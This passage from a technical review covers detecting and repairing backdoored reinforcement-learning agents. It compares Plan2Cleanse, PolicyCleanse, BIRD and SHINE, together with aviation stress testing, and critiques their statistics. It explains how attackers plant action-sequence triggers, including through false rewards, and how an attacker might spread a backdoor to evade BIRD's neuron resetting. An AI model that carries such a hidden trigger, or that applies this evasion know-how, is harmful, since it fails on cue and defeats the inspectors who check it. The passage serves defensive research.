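The lack of false positives in the same test is less informative for the humanoid than for the ant, because the humanoid's failure rule doesn't use the reward. Noise can misdirect the humanoid search, but it can't make a standing agent count as fallen.

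In the test that rewarded only wins and losses, the detection rate stayed close to 100% for both bodies, again on 30 seeds. The humanoid result is surprising. A candidate sequence lasts 10 steps and most matches last much longer, so the simulation presumably had to continue well past the sequence before the search received any reward. A humanoid agent also loses about half its ordinary races, so a search that looked only for defeats would follow many defeats unrelated to the backdoor.

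Random movements succeed on only 3% of humanoid seeds, so something must have guided the search. It may have been the check for falls, since Chen and colleagues explain that a failure rule can serve as an alternative reward. If so, the test shows that the search works with a good failure rule, and an inspector who knows only who won shouldn't expect the same result.

### How close the search comes to the attacker's trigger

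Chen and colleagues tested whether Plan2Cleanse recovers the planted trigger or finds some other way to make the agent fail. They compared 100 sequences found by Plan2Cleanse with the planted trigger and with 100 sequences of ordinary play by a clean agent. They used one planted trigger for each environment. The table shows average Euclidean distances.

| Target | Trigger to found sequences | Trigger to ordinary play | Found sequences to ordinary play |
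|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1.88 | 2.38 | 2.54 |
| Humanoid | 2.51 | 3.70 | 4.37 |
| Radio controller, highly responsive | 0.77 | 1.14 | 1.01 |
| Radio controller, moderately responsive | 0.68 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Radio controller, minimally responsive | 0.78 | 1.11 | 1.01 |

For the ant, the sequences found by the search were 21% closer to the trigger than ordinary play was. For the others, they were 30% to 33% closer. These differences are large compared with the variation between sequences, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. Two other distance measures gave the same ranking, including one that allows for sequences at different speeds.

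The found sequences were closer to the trigger than ordinary play was, but they may still be far from it. For the ant and the humanoid, the found sequences were even further from ordinary play than the trigger was. The search may simply have found unusual movements, which these agents tend to react to.

Random sequences, or sequences that make an agent fail for other reasons, would be a harder comparison than ordinary play. Suppose the planted trigger consists of small movements, while an agent that runs normally makes large ones. Random movements of medium size would then be closer to the trigger than ordinary play, even without a search. Chen and colleagues already had the random sequences from their baseline, so they could have included this comparison with little extra work. Without it, the distances are weak evidence that the search recovers the attacker's trigger.

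### Similar searches in aviation

Engineers used tree search to find failures in simulators before anyone applied it to backdoors. In adaptive stress testing, a program controls the disturbances around a system, such as wind or the movements of other aircraft, and learns which ones make the system fail. Lee and colleagues used it on prototypes of ACAS X, software that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close.

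ACAS X came as a finished program with a hidden internal state, so testing it was much like inspecting a recurrent agent without its weights. The search controlled the simulation only through the random seed at each step. A list of seeds determines everything that happens, so the search could return to any earlier position, including the contents of the system's memory, by restarting the simulation and replaying the list. Voronoi cells don't help here because two neighbouring seeds can produce completely different disturbances.

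The reward in adaptive stress testing has three parts:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the simulation ends in a failure,} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without one,} \\ \ln p(x \mid s) & \text{at every earlier step.} \end{cases}$$

Here $R_E$ is a fixed bonus, $d$ measures how close the system came to failing, and $p(x \mid s)$ is the probability density of the disturbance $x$ in state $s$. For aircraft, $d$ is the distance between them at their closest point, so the search can compare how near two unsuccessful attempts came to a collision. The final reward in PolicyCleanse lacks this information because every unsuccessful match gets the same penalty. For the humanoid, an inspector could similarly use the lowest height its centre of mass reaches.

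The probability term steers the search toward failures that are likely to happen in real flight. This would hinder a search for backdoors, because attackers choose triggers that ordinary opponents rarely perform. A trigger of 10 movements, each 100 times less likely than a normal one, would have its score lowered by 46 points. An inspector who borrows this method should leave the term out.

Lee and colleagues searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 rounds for each, and found a near mid-air collision in 18. They chose starting positions that were likely to lead to one, so this isn't an estimate of the risk in normal traffic. In several cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the few seconds before a pilot responded to the first instruction. Others required a pilot to start by doing the opposite of the software's instruction, which pilots don't normally do.

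Tree search has also done well against simpler methods in this field. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) compared it with random simulation and with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly shifts its sampling towards the best results so far. Tree search found more failures, and they were more severe and more likely. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) also chose tree search, citing its success in earlier stress tests. None of these systems contained a planted backdoor, so the results support planning as a way to find failures in general but provide little evidence about whether it can find triggers that give no warning until they are complete.

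A trained policy can replace the tree search. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) lists both tree search and trust region policy optimisation as ways to run the same kind of test. Trust region policy optimisation is a forerunner of the algorithm that trains the opponent in PolicyCleanse. An inspector could try both methods on a suspect agent with the same simulator and failure rule.

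Lee and colleagues also developed a version that runs two simulators side by side, one with the new software and one with the older system it was meant to replace. The search earns a reward when the new system fails and loses one when the old system fails, so it looks for weaknesses that only the new system has. If one simulator ran a suspect agent and the other a clean one, the same search would skip failures that both agents share and focus on those more likely to come from a backdoor. Plan2Cleanse and PolicyCleanse search only the suspect agent, so the inspector must make this comparison afterwards.

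## Removing a trigger by retraining the agent

After a successful search, the inspector has a set of pseudo-triggers and a recording of the agent failing after each one. An inspector who also has the agent's weights can use these recordings to retrain the agent. The inspector still doesn't know the attacker's trigger, so the retraining has to protect the agent against a sequence that may not be in the retraining data.

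### More training on ordinary games

The simplest repair is to keep training the agent on ordinary games, without using the pseudo-triggers. Wang and colleagues tried this on their own Trojan agents. They recorded 1,000 ordinary episodes, trained each agent on them for 200 epochs (passes through the data) and then played 1,000 games with the trigger in each environment. The table shows the agents' win rates and, in the last column, the share of the trigger's damage that the training undid.

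| Game | No trigger, before training | Trigger, before training | Trigger, after training | Damage undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal, ants | 49.9% | 23.8% | 39.0% | 58% |
| Run to Goal, humanoids | 47.1% | 9.9% | 5.0% | None |
| You Shall Not Pass, humanoids | 49.9% | 17.0% | 23.8% | 21% |
| Sumo, humanoids | 28.1% | 10.9% | 22.5% | 67% |

The humanoid in Run to Goal got worse, and the drop over 1,000 games was larger than chance would explain. Wang and colleagues suspect that it overfitted to the recordings. Another 500 epochs of training changed the win rates by no more than about one percentage point.

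They think the training stalled because ordinary games almost never contain the trigger. Fine-tuning on recordings minimises an average error,

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \text{ordinary play}}\left[\ell\left(\pi_\theta(h), a\right)\right],$$

where $h$ is everything the agent has observed so far in a match, $a$ is the recorded action and $\ell$ measures how far the agent's action is from it. A match with the trigger affects this average only if it is among the recordings. If one ordinary match in 100,000 happened to contain the trigger, a set of 1,000 matches would have a 1% chance of including it.

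If the trigger never appears in the retraining matches, the agent's response to it can change only as a side effect of training on ordinary play, because the same weights control both. This effect is probably small, since a Trojan agent already plays ordinary matches about as well as a clean one and retraining has little error to correct.

Later experiments make this repair look even weaker. Chen, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned BackdooRL agents to compare the results with those of their own method, BIRD. The ant's win rate after the trigger fell from 22.5% to 21.5%, whereas Wang and colleagues had seen it rise by 15 points. Wenbo Guo and Dawn Song worked on both papers, so the BIRD team is unlikely to have misunderstood the attack. The results may differ because the BIRD experiment trained the agents in a clean environment, while the earlier one used a fixed set of recordings.

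Fine-tuning also failed to remove the backdoors tested in *UNIDOOR* (2025), which control individual actions in two simple tasks, Acrobot and Pendulum. The attack gradually became less successful over 1 million steps of fine-tuning in Acrobot and 5 million in Pendulum. A variant of fine-tuning that keeps changing the learning rate reduced the attack's success less and harmed ordinary performance.

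*Fox in the Henhouse* (2025) describes an attack that plants a backdoor through an opponent supplied for training. Further games against normal players lowered the trigger's success rate by only 5%. Opponents who knew the trigger and used it 30% of the time still cut the agent's performance by 81.4%.

### Correcting recorded failures

The PolicyCleanse repair adds the missing matches to the training data. Guo and colleagues go through each recorded failure one step at a time. At step $n$ they return the simulator to the recorded state $s_n$ and look for the sequence of actions that brings the target agent the highest return from there:

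$$\hat{a}_n, \hat{a}_{n+1}, \ldots = \arg\max \sum_{t=n}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(\hat{s}_t, \hat{a}_t), \qquad \hat{s}_n = s_n.$$

They keep only the first action, $\hat{a}_n$, replace the agent's original action with it, and move on to the next recorded state. They use policy gradients, the family of methods that includes PPO, for this optimisation. Finally, they retrain the agent by behavioural cloning on a mixture of corrected failures and ordinary self-play episodes.

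Suppose a humanoid has three steps left in a match. It earns 2 points for each step of running, loses 10 points for falling over, and earns nothing for leaning back or regaining its balance. In the recording, a pseudo-trigger makes it lean back, fall and lie still, for a total of −10 points. The table shows the correction at each step, without discounting.

| Recorded state | Recorded action | Best total after that action | Best total after another action | Corrected action |
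|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright, three steps left | Lean back | 2 (regain balance, then run) | 6 (run three times) | Run |
| Off balance, two steps left | Lean further and fall | −10 | 2 (regain balance, then run) | Regain balance |
| On the ground, one step left | Lie still | 0 | 0 | No change |

No agent could play the corrected episode from start to finish, because a humanoid that runs at the first step won't be off balance at the second. The episode is still useful for training, since the agent learns from the first step how to avoid losing its balance and from the second how to regain it. It learns nothing from the third step, when it can no longer recover, so the inspector could cut each recording at that point.

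The optimisation has to choose the later actions as well as the first. If the triggered agent chose them, it would lean back at the second step and fall at the third. Running at the first step would then total −8 points, hardly better than the original −10.

A recurrent agent also has to process each recording in order during retraining, so that its memory contains the pseudo-trigger when it reaches the corrected actions. If the inspector shuffled the steps and trained on each one separately, the agent would learn the corrections with an empty memory, when the backdoor is probably inactive anyway.

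Guo and colleagues mention that a clean agent could supply the corrected actions instead, which needs only one query per step. But a buyer with an equally good clean agent could use it and discard the suspect one. This method makes more sense if the clean agent is weaker but can still stay on its feet.

### How much data the repair needs

Guo and colleagues used 10,000 ordinary episodes for the ant and 100,000 for each humanoid game. They retrained a randomly chosen Trojan agent for 20 epochs and then tested it against an opponent that performed the attacker's real trigger. The agent's win rate, averaged over 10 runs, rose significantly.

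The best number of pseudo-triggers depended on the game. About 1,500 were enough for the humanoids, but the ant got worse with more than 1,000. The difference may come from how much of the training data consisted of corrected episodes. If each pseudo-trigger contributes one corrected episode, 1,000 such episodes make up about 9% of the ant's training data, while 1,500 make up only 1.5% of a humanoid's. Too many corrected episodes could distort the ant's ordinary play. If so, adding ordinary episodes in the same proportion should prevent the decline.

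The repair beat plain fine-tuning in all four games, by at least three percentage points in win rate. At win rates around 40%, each agent would have to play about 2,000 matches before a gap as small as three points clearly stood out from chance.

Guo and colleagues gave both methods the same amount of data, so plain fine-tuning presumably had far more than the 1,000 episodes used in the original BackdooRL experiment. Plain fine-tuning also raised the win rate significantly in Run to Goal with ants and in You Shall Not Pass. In the game with the smallest gap between the two methods, correcting the failures added little to the gain from plain fine-tuning. The gains from plain fine-tuning are hard to reconcile with the BIRD experiment, where ordinary training achieved almost nothing in the same two games.

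If the 1,500 humanoid recordings last 60 steps each, they contain 90,000 states, and each state needs its own optimisation. Completing the repair in about two hours would require 12 or 13 optimisations per second, even with no time spent on retraining. Each optimisation must therefore be brief, so the corrected actions are probably good but not the best possible.

Chen and colleagues, who developed Plan2Cleanse, later ran the PolicyCleanse repair with 50,000 state-action pairs. This is a small fraction of the original data, in which 100,000 ordinary episodes of 60 steps would alone provide 6 million pairs. The smaller training set may explain why the repair raised their humanoid's win rate in games with the trigger only from 34.7% to 39.7%.

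An inspector without access to the weights can't run this repair on the original network but could use the same recordings to train a replacement. Behavioural cloning needs only observations and actions, and Chen and colleagues used it to build complete Trojan agents from 2,500 episodes each. If the new network imitated only ordinary and corrected episodes, its training data would contain no examples of the failure that the trigger causes. None of these papers tested this approach, and the copy might play worse than the original. Recording 100,000 episodes would also take millions of queries.

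### How BIRD restores a trigger

BIRD is based on how attackers usually train a backdoor into an agent. In attacks such as TrojDRL, the attacker gives the agent a very high reward for taking the bad action when the trigger is present. The agent's value network learns from these false rewards, so its estimate of future return jumps when the trigger appears, even though the real return is about to fall sharply.

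Chen, Guo and colleagues therefore search for a change $\Delta$ to the observation that makes this estimate as high as possible:

$$\max_\Delta \; \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[Q\left(s+\Delta,\, \pi(s+\Delta)\right)\right] - \lambda_1 R_1(\Delta) - \lambda_2 R_2(\Delta).$$

Here $Q$ is the value network's estimate, and $R_1$ and $R_2$ are penalties with weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. PolicyCleanse and Plan2Cleanse search for inputs that lower the agent's real return, while BIRD searches for inputs that raise its predicted return.

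The penalties favour changes that look like a typical trigger patch. $R_1$ adds up the sizes of all the changes, so it favours small patches. $R_2$ adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, so it favours solid ones. For example, if each changed pixel changes by 1, a 3×3 block and nine scattered pixels both have an $R_1$ of 9. But away from the edge of the image, the block has an $R_2$ of 12, while the scattered pixels have an $R_2$ of 36.

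BIRD uses a small network to produce a probability distribution for each pixel, then samples changes from these distributions. This gives a less noisy result than optimising the pixels directly. The network can also produce a different change for each state, in case the trigger moves.

Next, BIRD checks whether the restored trigger really harms the agent. The inspector runs the agent with and without the trigger and calculates

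$$\phi = \frac{\text{average return with trigger} - \text{average return without it}}{\text{largest possible difference}}.$$

BIRD flags the agent if $\phi$ is −0.9 or lower. If the largest possible difference is 300 points, an agent whose score falls from 300 to 10 has a $\phi$ of −0.97 and fails the check. An agent whose score falls from 300 to 50 has a $\phi$ of −0.83 and passes, although it has lost most of its score. For a clean agent, the change that raises the predicted return should improve the real return or barely affect it.

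Chen, Guo and colleagues tested BIRD's ability to detect backdoors on five backdoored and five clean agents per task. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged agents that have a backdoor with the share of backdoored agents that the method flags. BIRD scored 1.000 in a cooperative StarCraft task. In the Atari game Qbert, it scored 0.909 because it flagged all five backdoored agents but also one clean agent.

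In You Shall Not Pass, BIRD scored only 0.667. With five agents of each kind, it must have flagged at least one clean agent to get this score, and flagging all ten agents would give the same score.

The reasoning behind BIRD also fits this game less well. BackdooRL agents learn to fail by imitating recordings, without a false reward for failing. A value network trained on the real rewards would predict a low return after the trigger, so searching for high predictions would lead away from the trigger.

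### How BIRD removes the backdoor

Chen, Guo and colleagues first tried adding the restored trigger to the agent's observations and retraining the agent with the real rewards. The agent learned to cope with the restored trigger but often still failed on the attacker's trigger. Varying the restored trigger with random noise helped only if the restored trigger was already very similar to the attacker's.

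They then compared which neurons the two triggers activated and found that the most active ones largely overlapped. BIRD therefore shows the agent the restored trigger, picks the 10 to 30 most active neurons and resets their weights to zero. Finally, it retrains the whole network with PPO on a mixture of observations with and without the restored trigger.

To protect ordinary performance, the retrained policy must stay close to the original one on clean observations. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this closeness, and it is zero if the two policies choose every action with the same probabilities. Suppose the original agent moves left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1. A new policy that moves left with probability 0.8 has a divergence of about 0.04, and one that moves left with probability 0.5 has a divergence of about 0.51.

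The BIRD paper justifies keeping the KL divergence small with a bound in which the change in return is at most a constant $C$ times the largest divergence. No fixed $C$ works for very small changes. In a one-step game that pays 1 point for the right action, raising that action's probability from 0.5 to 0.51 changes the expected return by 0.01 and produces a divergence of 0.0002, so $C$ must be at least 50. Raising it to only 0.501 requires a $C$ of at least 500. A bound based on the square root of the divergence avoids this problem, so keeping the divergence small is still a sensible safeguard, but it protects less than the paper's formula implies.

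The results below are averages over five backdoored agents, each tested in 1,000 games. The Atari rows show scores and the others show win rates. QMIX and COMA are methods for training a cooperating team.

| Task | No trigger, before repair | Trigger, before repair | Trigger, after fine-tuning | Trigger, after BIRD | No trigger, after BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 298 | 8 | 11 | 269 | 320 |
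| Space Invaders | 610 | 19 | 21 | 543 | 529 |
| Qbert | 13,488 | 150 | 173 | 12,694 | 13,389 |
| Seaquest | 1,719 | 146 | 159 | 1,686 | 1,741 |
| StarCraft, QMIX | 74.4% | 6.5% | 6.7% | 70.9% | 70.2% |
| StarCraft, COMA | 93.0% | 1.3% | 5.3% | 90.7% | 89.2% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 52.8% | 16.5% | 18.4% | 46.7% | 48.2% |
| Sumo, humanoids | 28.9% | 11.2% | 12.5% | 25.1% | 27.2% |
| Run to Goal, ants | 49.7% | 22.5% | 21.5% | 43.1% | 44.2% |

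BIRD undid most of the damage in every task, including the three with action-sequence triggers. The repair also lowered ordinary performance in some tasks, reducing the ant's win rate by 5.5 percentage points and the Space Invaders score by 13%. The good result in You Shall Not Pass is surprising given how poorly BIRD detected backdoors there. Resetting the most active neurons may damage the backdoor even when the restored trigger is a poor match.

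An attacker who knows about BIRD might try to avoid highly active neurons. Chen, Guo and colleagues simulated this in Space Invaders by penalising large weights while they planted the backdoor. BIRD still raised the agent's score with the trigger present from 170 to 512, while its score without the trigger fell from 582 to 563.

Another group has since tested BIRD in the Plan2Cleanse experiments on Atari games, where it restored nearly all of the lost score in Pong and about half in Breakout. None of these papers compares BIRD directly with the PolicyCleanse repair. Chen, Guo and colleagues left PolicyCleanse out of their comparisons because it had no public code at the time.

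### Working backwards from failures with SHINE

BIRD needs an environment that the attacker can't tamper with. *SHINE* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) argues that this requirement is often unrealistic. For example, the developer of a self-driving car would need a simulator of real roads and traffic, and once a third party releases one, attackers can use it too. SHINE therefore works in the environment where the agent already operates, and the trigger may appear there at any time. It needs the agent's policy network but not the value network.

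SHINE recovers the trigger by explaining the agent's past failures. It first collects episodes and fits a model, called EDGE, that predicts each episode's final result from its steps and gives every step a weight. In episodes the agent lost, the steps with the highest weights are the most likely to contain the trigger.

The second stage looks for the part of the observation that caused the agent's action at those steps. SHINE multiplies the observation $s$ by a mask $m$ of zeros and ones, $\tilde{s} = s \odot m$, and looks for a mask that hides as much as possible without changing the agent's action. Suppose an observation has six numbers and the agent responds by throwing itself to the ground. If it still does so when the mask hides all but the fourth and fifth numbers, which describe the opponent's left arm, then the arm's position is probably part of the trigger.

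For a patch trigger, SHINE averages the selected pixels over the suspicious steps. For an action-sequence trigger, it takes a continuous stretch of suspicious steps from each episode and averages the selected features across episodes at each step.

This method should work best when the agent reacts to the trigger at once. A BackdooRL agent can fall many steps after the trigger ends. The step that best predicts a defeat may then be the start of the fall, and the mask may select features of the agent's own body. Averaging would also blur a trigger whose speed or starting position varies. Yu and colleagues argue more generally that methods that depend on a trigger's pattern fail against triggers based on sequences of behaviour.

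For the repair, Yuan and colleagues add the recovered trigger to the environment and retrain the agent with PPO. The objective is

$$\max_{\hat{\pi}} \; \hat{\eta}(\hat{\pi}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\eta(\hat{\pi}) - \eta(\pi)| \leq \epsilon,$$

where $\pi$ is the original policy, $\hat{\pi}$ the retrained one, $\hat{\eta}$ the expected return in the environment with the trigger and $\eta$ the expected return without it. They enforce the constraint through the KL divergence and rely on the same bound as BIRD.

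They also prove that, if the optimisation succeeds, the retrained agent does at least as well as before in the environment with the trigger. The proof doesn't establish how much better it will do. The guarantee applies only to the environment used for retraining, so if SHINE recovers the wrong trigger, it doesn't cover the attacker's trigger.

Yuan and colleagues tested SHINE in seven environments against patch triggers, action-sequence triggers and attacks on cooperating teams. They report that it recovered the triggers faithfully, improved the agents' performance when the trigger was present and outperformed several other defences, including the observation filter by Bharti and colleagues. It also didn't harm clean agents, so an inspector can use it on a flagged agent even if the search flagged it by mistake.

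Chen and colleagues could not reproduce SHINE's published performance on Atari games, even after using the official code and exchanging several emails with SHINE's first author about the configuration. They left SHINE out of their comparison and, in their remark about the attempt, did not say how far short they fell. The failure could have come from a missing setting or an unreliable method, and the attempt did not cover action-sequence triggers. Still, an inspector should test SHINE on an agent with a known backdoor before relying on it.

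Guo and Huang used SHINE's public code only for detection, so their experiment can't settle whether the repair works.

SHINE is also limited to recovering triggers from episodes that contain them. A buyer who inspects an agent before using it has no such episodes unless a search produces them. PolicyCleanse or Plan2Cleanse could provoke the failures, and SHINE could then identify which of the opponent's movements mattered.

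### Does the repair carry over to the attacker's trigger?

The BIRD experiments are the most direct test of retraining alone. Chen, Guo and colleagues retrained some agents on the restored trigger without resetting any neurons, then tested them with the attacker's trigger. In You Shall Not Pass, the win rate rose from 16.5% to 29.5%, compared with 46.7% when they also reset neurons. In the StarCraft task with COMA, it rose from 1.3% to only 6.7%, compared with 90.7% with resetting. In Qbert, they report a result of zero, lower than the 150 points the agent scored before any repair.

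Retraining on one restored trigger removed less than half as much of the trigger's effect as BIRD did in You Shall Not Pass, and almost none in the other two tasks. PolicyCleanse did better against the real trigger without resetting neurons, but it trained on a thousand or more different pseudo-triggers. BackdooRL agents also tend to react to approximate matches to the trigger, so a varied collection is more likely to include sequences close to the real one. Variety probably matters more than quantity, because a thousand copies of one pseudo-trigger with a little noise would resemble the variation that failed in the BIRD experiments.

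An inspector can test whether retraining protects the agent against triggers left out of the training data, even without knowing the attacker's trigger. Suppose the search has found 1,800 pseudo-triggers. The inspector groups similar ones together, sets aside whole groups totaling 300 sequences, and retrains the agent on the other 1,500. If none of the 300 makes the retrained agent fail, the true failure rate for sequences of that kind is probably below 1%. Choosing the 300 at random would be a weaker test, because most of them would closely resemble sequences used in retraining.

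An agent can fail less often after retraining even though the trigger still works. The humanoid that won 29.5% of its games in You Shall Not Pass had improved by 13 percentage points, but the trigger was almost certainly still making it lose games. The gap between the repaired agent's results with and without the trigger is a better measure than the failure rate. After the full BIRD repair, this gap was 1.5 percentage points in You Shall Not Pass, 2.1 in Sumo and 1.1 for the ant, small enough to be due to chance. Wang and colleagues give only the results with the trigger after fine-tuning, so readers can't calculate the gap for their agents.

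An attacker could also plant two backdoors that rely on different neurons. BIRD and SHINE both assume there is only one. Retraining on pseudo-triggers for the first backdoor might then leave the second intact, and an inspector who stopped after one successful repair would miss it.

### Checking a repaired agent

The most direct way to check the repair is to play the attacker's trigger, but an inspector rarely knows it. The inspector can instead build a Trojan agent of the same design with a known trigger, put it through the same search and repair, and then play that trigger. This tests the procedure rather than the suspect agent, but it would reveal a repair that works only on the inspector's pseudo-triggers.

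The test should start from many positions, including ones where the trigger worked before the repair. If the inspector runs 1,000 games with the trigger and 1,000 without, the margin of error for the difference in win rates is about 4.4 percentage points. Reducing it to 2 points takes about 4,800 games of each kind. The inspector should also test the trigger on a clean agent if one is available. If the trigger is standing still for 25 steps, the opponent may lose time in a race by performing it, so a fully repaired agent could win more often than usual. An ordinary win rate might therefore hide some remaining damage.

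The inspector then needs to run a new search on the repaired agent, because replaying the old pseudo-triggers proves little when the agent has just trained on them. The new search should use new seeds and preferably a different method, since the repair may have fixed only the sequences that the first method tends to find. It also needs more seeds. Suppose a search succeeded on 11.6% of seeds before the repair, and the repair halved that rate. With 25 seeds, the inspector would have a 78% chance of finding the remaining backdoor, and would need 51 seeds for a 95% chance.

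Finally, the inspector has to compare the agent's ordinary performance before and after the repair. With 1,000 games before and 1,000 after, a drop of 5.5 percentage points, like the one in BIRD's ant, would be just large enough to detect. The test should include opponents with different styles. The ordinary episodes in the PolicyCleanse repair come from games the agent plays against itself, so the repaired agent may have become worse against opponents who play differently. The inspector should record returns and ties as well as wins, because a repaired agent that no longer falls but stands still could turn defeats into ties.

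If the fresh search finds new sequences that degrade the agent, the inspector can add them to the training data and repeat the repair. Each round should make the next search harder. If new sequences are still as easy to find after several rounds as they were at the start, the agent probably has a broader weakness than a single planted trigger, and the buyer is better off rejecting the agent.

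## Correcting the agent's actions without changing its weights

The PolicyCleanse repair searches for a better action at each moment of a recorded failure, then trains the agent to imitate those actions. Plan2Cleanse skips the training. It searches for a better action during the match and executes it in place of the agent's own. Chen and colleagues call this replanning. The network's weights don't change, so a buyer without access to them can use the method.

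### From a known trigger to a warning

Replanning starts from the tree of opponent actions left over from the search for triggers. Plan2Cleanse marks the position where each confirmed trigger ended as dangerous, along with a fixed number of positions before it. If the trigger has 10 steps and the method goes back three positions, the marks begin after the seventh step. Going back further gives an earlier warning, but ordinary opponents are more likely to perform the first few movements of a trigger by chance than the whole sequence. The paper's parameter table doesn't include how far back Chen and colleagues went.

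During a match, the safeguard checks whether the opponent's latest action falls in the Voronoi cell of a known trigger action, meaning it is closer to that action than to any other the search tried. The check takes very little computation, but the cell can be large where the search tried few alternatives. In the earlier two-step example, the harmful second action's cell covered almost half of the possible range. A large cell catches variations of the trigger but also flags harmless movements, and each false alarm may replace a good action. Chen and colleagues don't report how often the check raises an alarm in ordinary ant or humanoid matches.

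The live match will also rarely pass through exactly the same states as the simulated matches. The pseudocode tests the opponent's action but has no rule for mapping the current state to a position in the tree, so anyone reimplementing the method has to decide how similar two states must be to count as the same.

### Choosing a replacement action

If the check raises an alarm, the planner does the following:

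1. It simulates the next $H$ steps with the agent's own actions.
2. It repeats the simulation many times, adding a little random noise to the agent's actions in the first few steps and letting the agent act normally after that.
3. It adds up the agent's discounted rewards in each simulation, $\sum_{j=1}^{H}\gamma^{j-1}r_j$.
4. It executes the first action from the simulation with the highest total.

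The check starts again at the next step. For the ant and the humanoid, each correction uses 500 simulations, and the noise in each number of the action has a standard deviation of 0.1.

Suppose an action is a single number that controls how far a humanoid leans. The agent is about to choose −0.30, which would lean the humanoid backwards, and the planner simulates four steps ahead without discounting rewards. The table shows the rewards in four of the simulations.

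| First action | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 (the agent's own) | 2 | 1 | 0 | −10 (falls) | −7 |
| −0.25 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −10 (falls) | −6 |
| −0.42 | 1 | −10 (falls) | 0 | 0 | −9 |
| −0.13 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

The planner executes −0.13, although this action earns less at the first step than the agent's own action. If it had looked only three steps ahead, it would have chosen −0.25, and the humanoid would have fallen one step later. In the humanoid experiments by Chen and colleagues, the gain in win rate rose quickly as the planner looked further ahead and levelled off at four steps.

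The agent's own action is always among the candidates, so the planner never picks an action that scores worse in the simulation. This doesn't guarantee a better result in the match, because the total of 5 also depends on the noisy actions at later steps, which the agent won't repeat by itself if the alarm stops.

Every simulation in this tree search starts at the current state and draws fresh noise, so two simulations almost never share a position after the first step. The search therefore hardly builds a tree, and in practice it tries 500 short plans and keeps the best.

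The paper's two versions of the procedure are also inconsistent about how many steps get noise. With the setting used for the ant and the humanoid, the short version adds noise to two steps and the full version to four. Too little noise makes the planner merely copy the Trojan agent, while too much makes the estimates unreliable. Independent noise worked best for the ant, but the humanoid did better with noise that changes gradually from one step to the next.

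### What replanning depends on

The defender has to see the opponent's action before the agent acts. In the game model, both players choose at the same time, so a real safeguard may have to react one step late. In the wrestling and running games, an outside observer would also have to infer the opponent's action, a list of control signals, from its movements. The radio controller doesn't have this problem because the malicious device sends it measurements directly.

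The planner also needs a simulator that can start from the live state, and a model of the opponent. The pseudocode uses the default opponent policy even for the current step, when the defender already knows what the opponent did. If the default opponent plays normally, the simulated opponent abandons the trigger halfway through. Nothing then causes the simulated agent to fail, so the planner may rate the agent's own action as safe. It might be better to let the simulated opponent finish the trigger that raised the alarm.

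Finally, the method corrects the agent's actions but leaves its observations unchanged, so the opponent can still complete the trigger and a recurrent agent can still store it in memory. Chen and colleagues argue that the original policy can safely take over again once the system returns to a normal state. But the original BackdooRL agents remembered their trigger for hundreds of steps, so a similar agent could start failing as soon as the corrections stop. The safeguard would have to keep correcting it until the memory faded.

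Once the agent has fully switched to its losing behaviour, the planner has fewer useful options, because every candidate is a small variation on what the triggered policy would do. The method should therefore work best early, before the switch is complete.

### Results when the opponent uses the trigger

Chen and colleagues compared replanning with the PolicyCleanse repair in Run to Goal. With the trigger, their humanoid won 34.7% of its games without repair, 39.7% after PolicyCleanse and 53.3% with replanning. A benign agent won 47.0%. The ant won more often after PolicyCleanse (40.3%) than with replanning (31.3%). Chen and colleagues attribute replanning's weaker result on the ant to trigger behaviour that is subtler and more spread out over time. This fits the original BackdooRL attack, in which the ant's losing policy took about four times as many steps to lose as the humanoid's. Planning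 five steps ahead may not reveal much difference between a slow defeat and normal play.

All six win rates are multiples of a third of a percentage point, which suggests that each comes from 300 games. If so, the margin of error for a difference between two of them is about 8 points. Replanning would then be clearly better than PolicyCleanse on the humanoid and slightly worse on the ant, but the gap between replanning and the benign humanoid could be due to chance.

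If that gap is real, the planner did more than remove the backdoor. The trigger put the humanoid 12.3 points below the benign agent, and replanning added 18.6. Chen and colleagues suggest that replanning also stabilises the humanoid's movements. A planner that tests 500 plans before an action could help any agent, even one without a backdoor.

The paper doesn't test a benign agent with the same planner, which is the obvious control. It runs only the trigger search on benign agents. Since that search finds nothing on a benign agent, the planner would never start by itself, and the experimenter would have to switch it on whenever the Trojan agent's safeguard raises an alarm. If the benign agent then won about 53% of its games, replanning would have removed the backdoor's whole effect. If it won 65%, the repaired agent would still be 12 points behind it.

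The trigger also did fairly mild damage in this test. In the original BackdooRL experiments, the trigger cut the humanoid's win rate in the same game from 47.1% to 9.9%, so these results don't show how well replanning works on an agent that almost always loses once triggered. PolicyCleanse was at a disadvantage because its repair used far less data than in its original paper.

In the radio network, a benign controller delivered an average data rate of 12.1 GB/s. With replanning, the Trojan controllers stayed above 11.5 GB/s, or 95% of that rate, even when they responded to the trigger only moderately or rarely. PolicyCleanse recovered less, and the gap was wider for the less responsive controllers. Controllers that rarely respond to the trigger do little damage even without replanning, so their high data rates are weaker evidence that it works.

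### What each correction costs

The figure of 2,000 simulated steps per correction for the ant and the humanoid comes from the paper's text. The parameter table lists five steps instead of four for each of the 500 simulations, which would make 2,500. The difference hardly matters, because looking more than four steps ahead brought little benefit.

For the radio controller, the text describes 50 one-step simulations, but the table lists 10 five-step simulations. Both total 50 simulated steps, so the measured delay of 26.1 milliseconds is plausible for either. The five-step version compares fewer actions, but by their effect over time. The one-step version considers only immediate effects, so it would miss a disconnection that the controller causes three steps later.

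Retraining is done once, but replanning has to be repeated in every match, so the computing budgets of the different repairs, which Chen and colleagues describe as similar, are similar only for a short time. Correcting the agent at each step of a 25-step trigger takes 50,000 simulated steps, as many as the state-action pairs on which they retrained the agent for PolicyCleanse.

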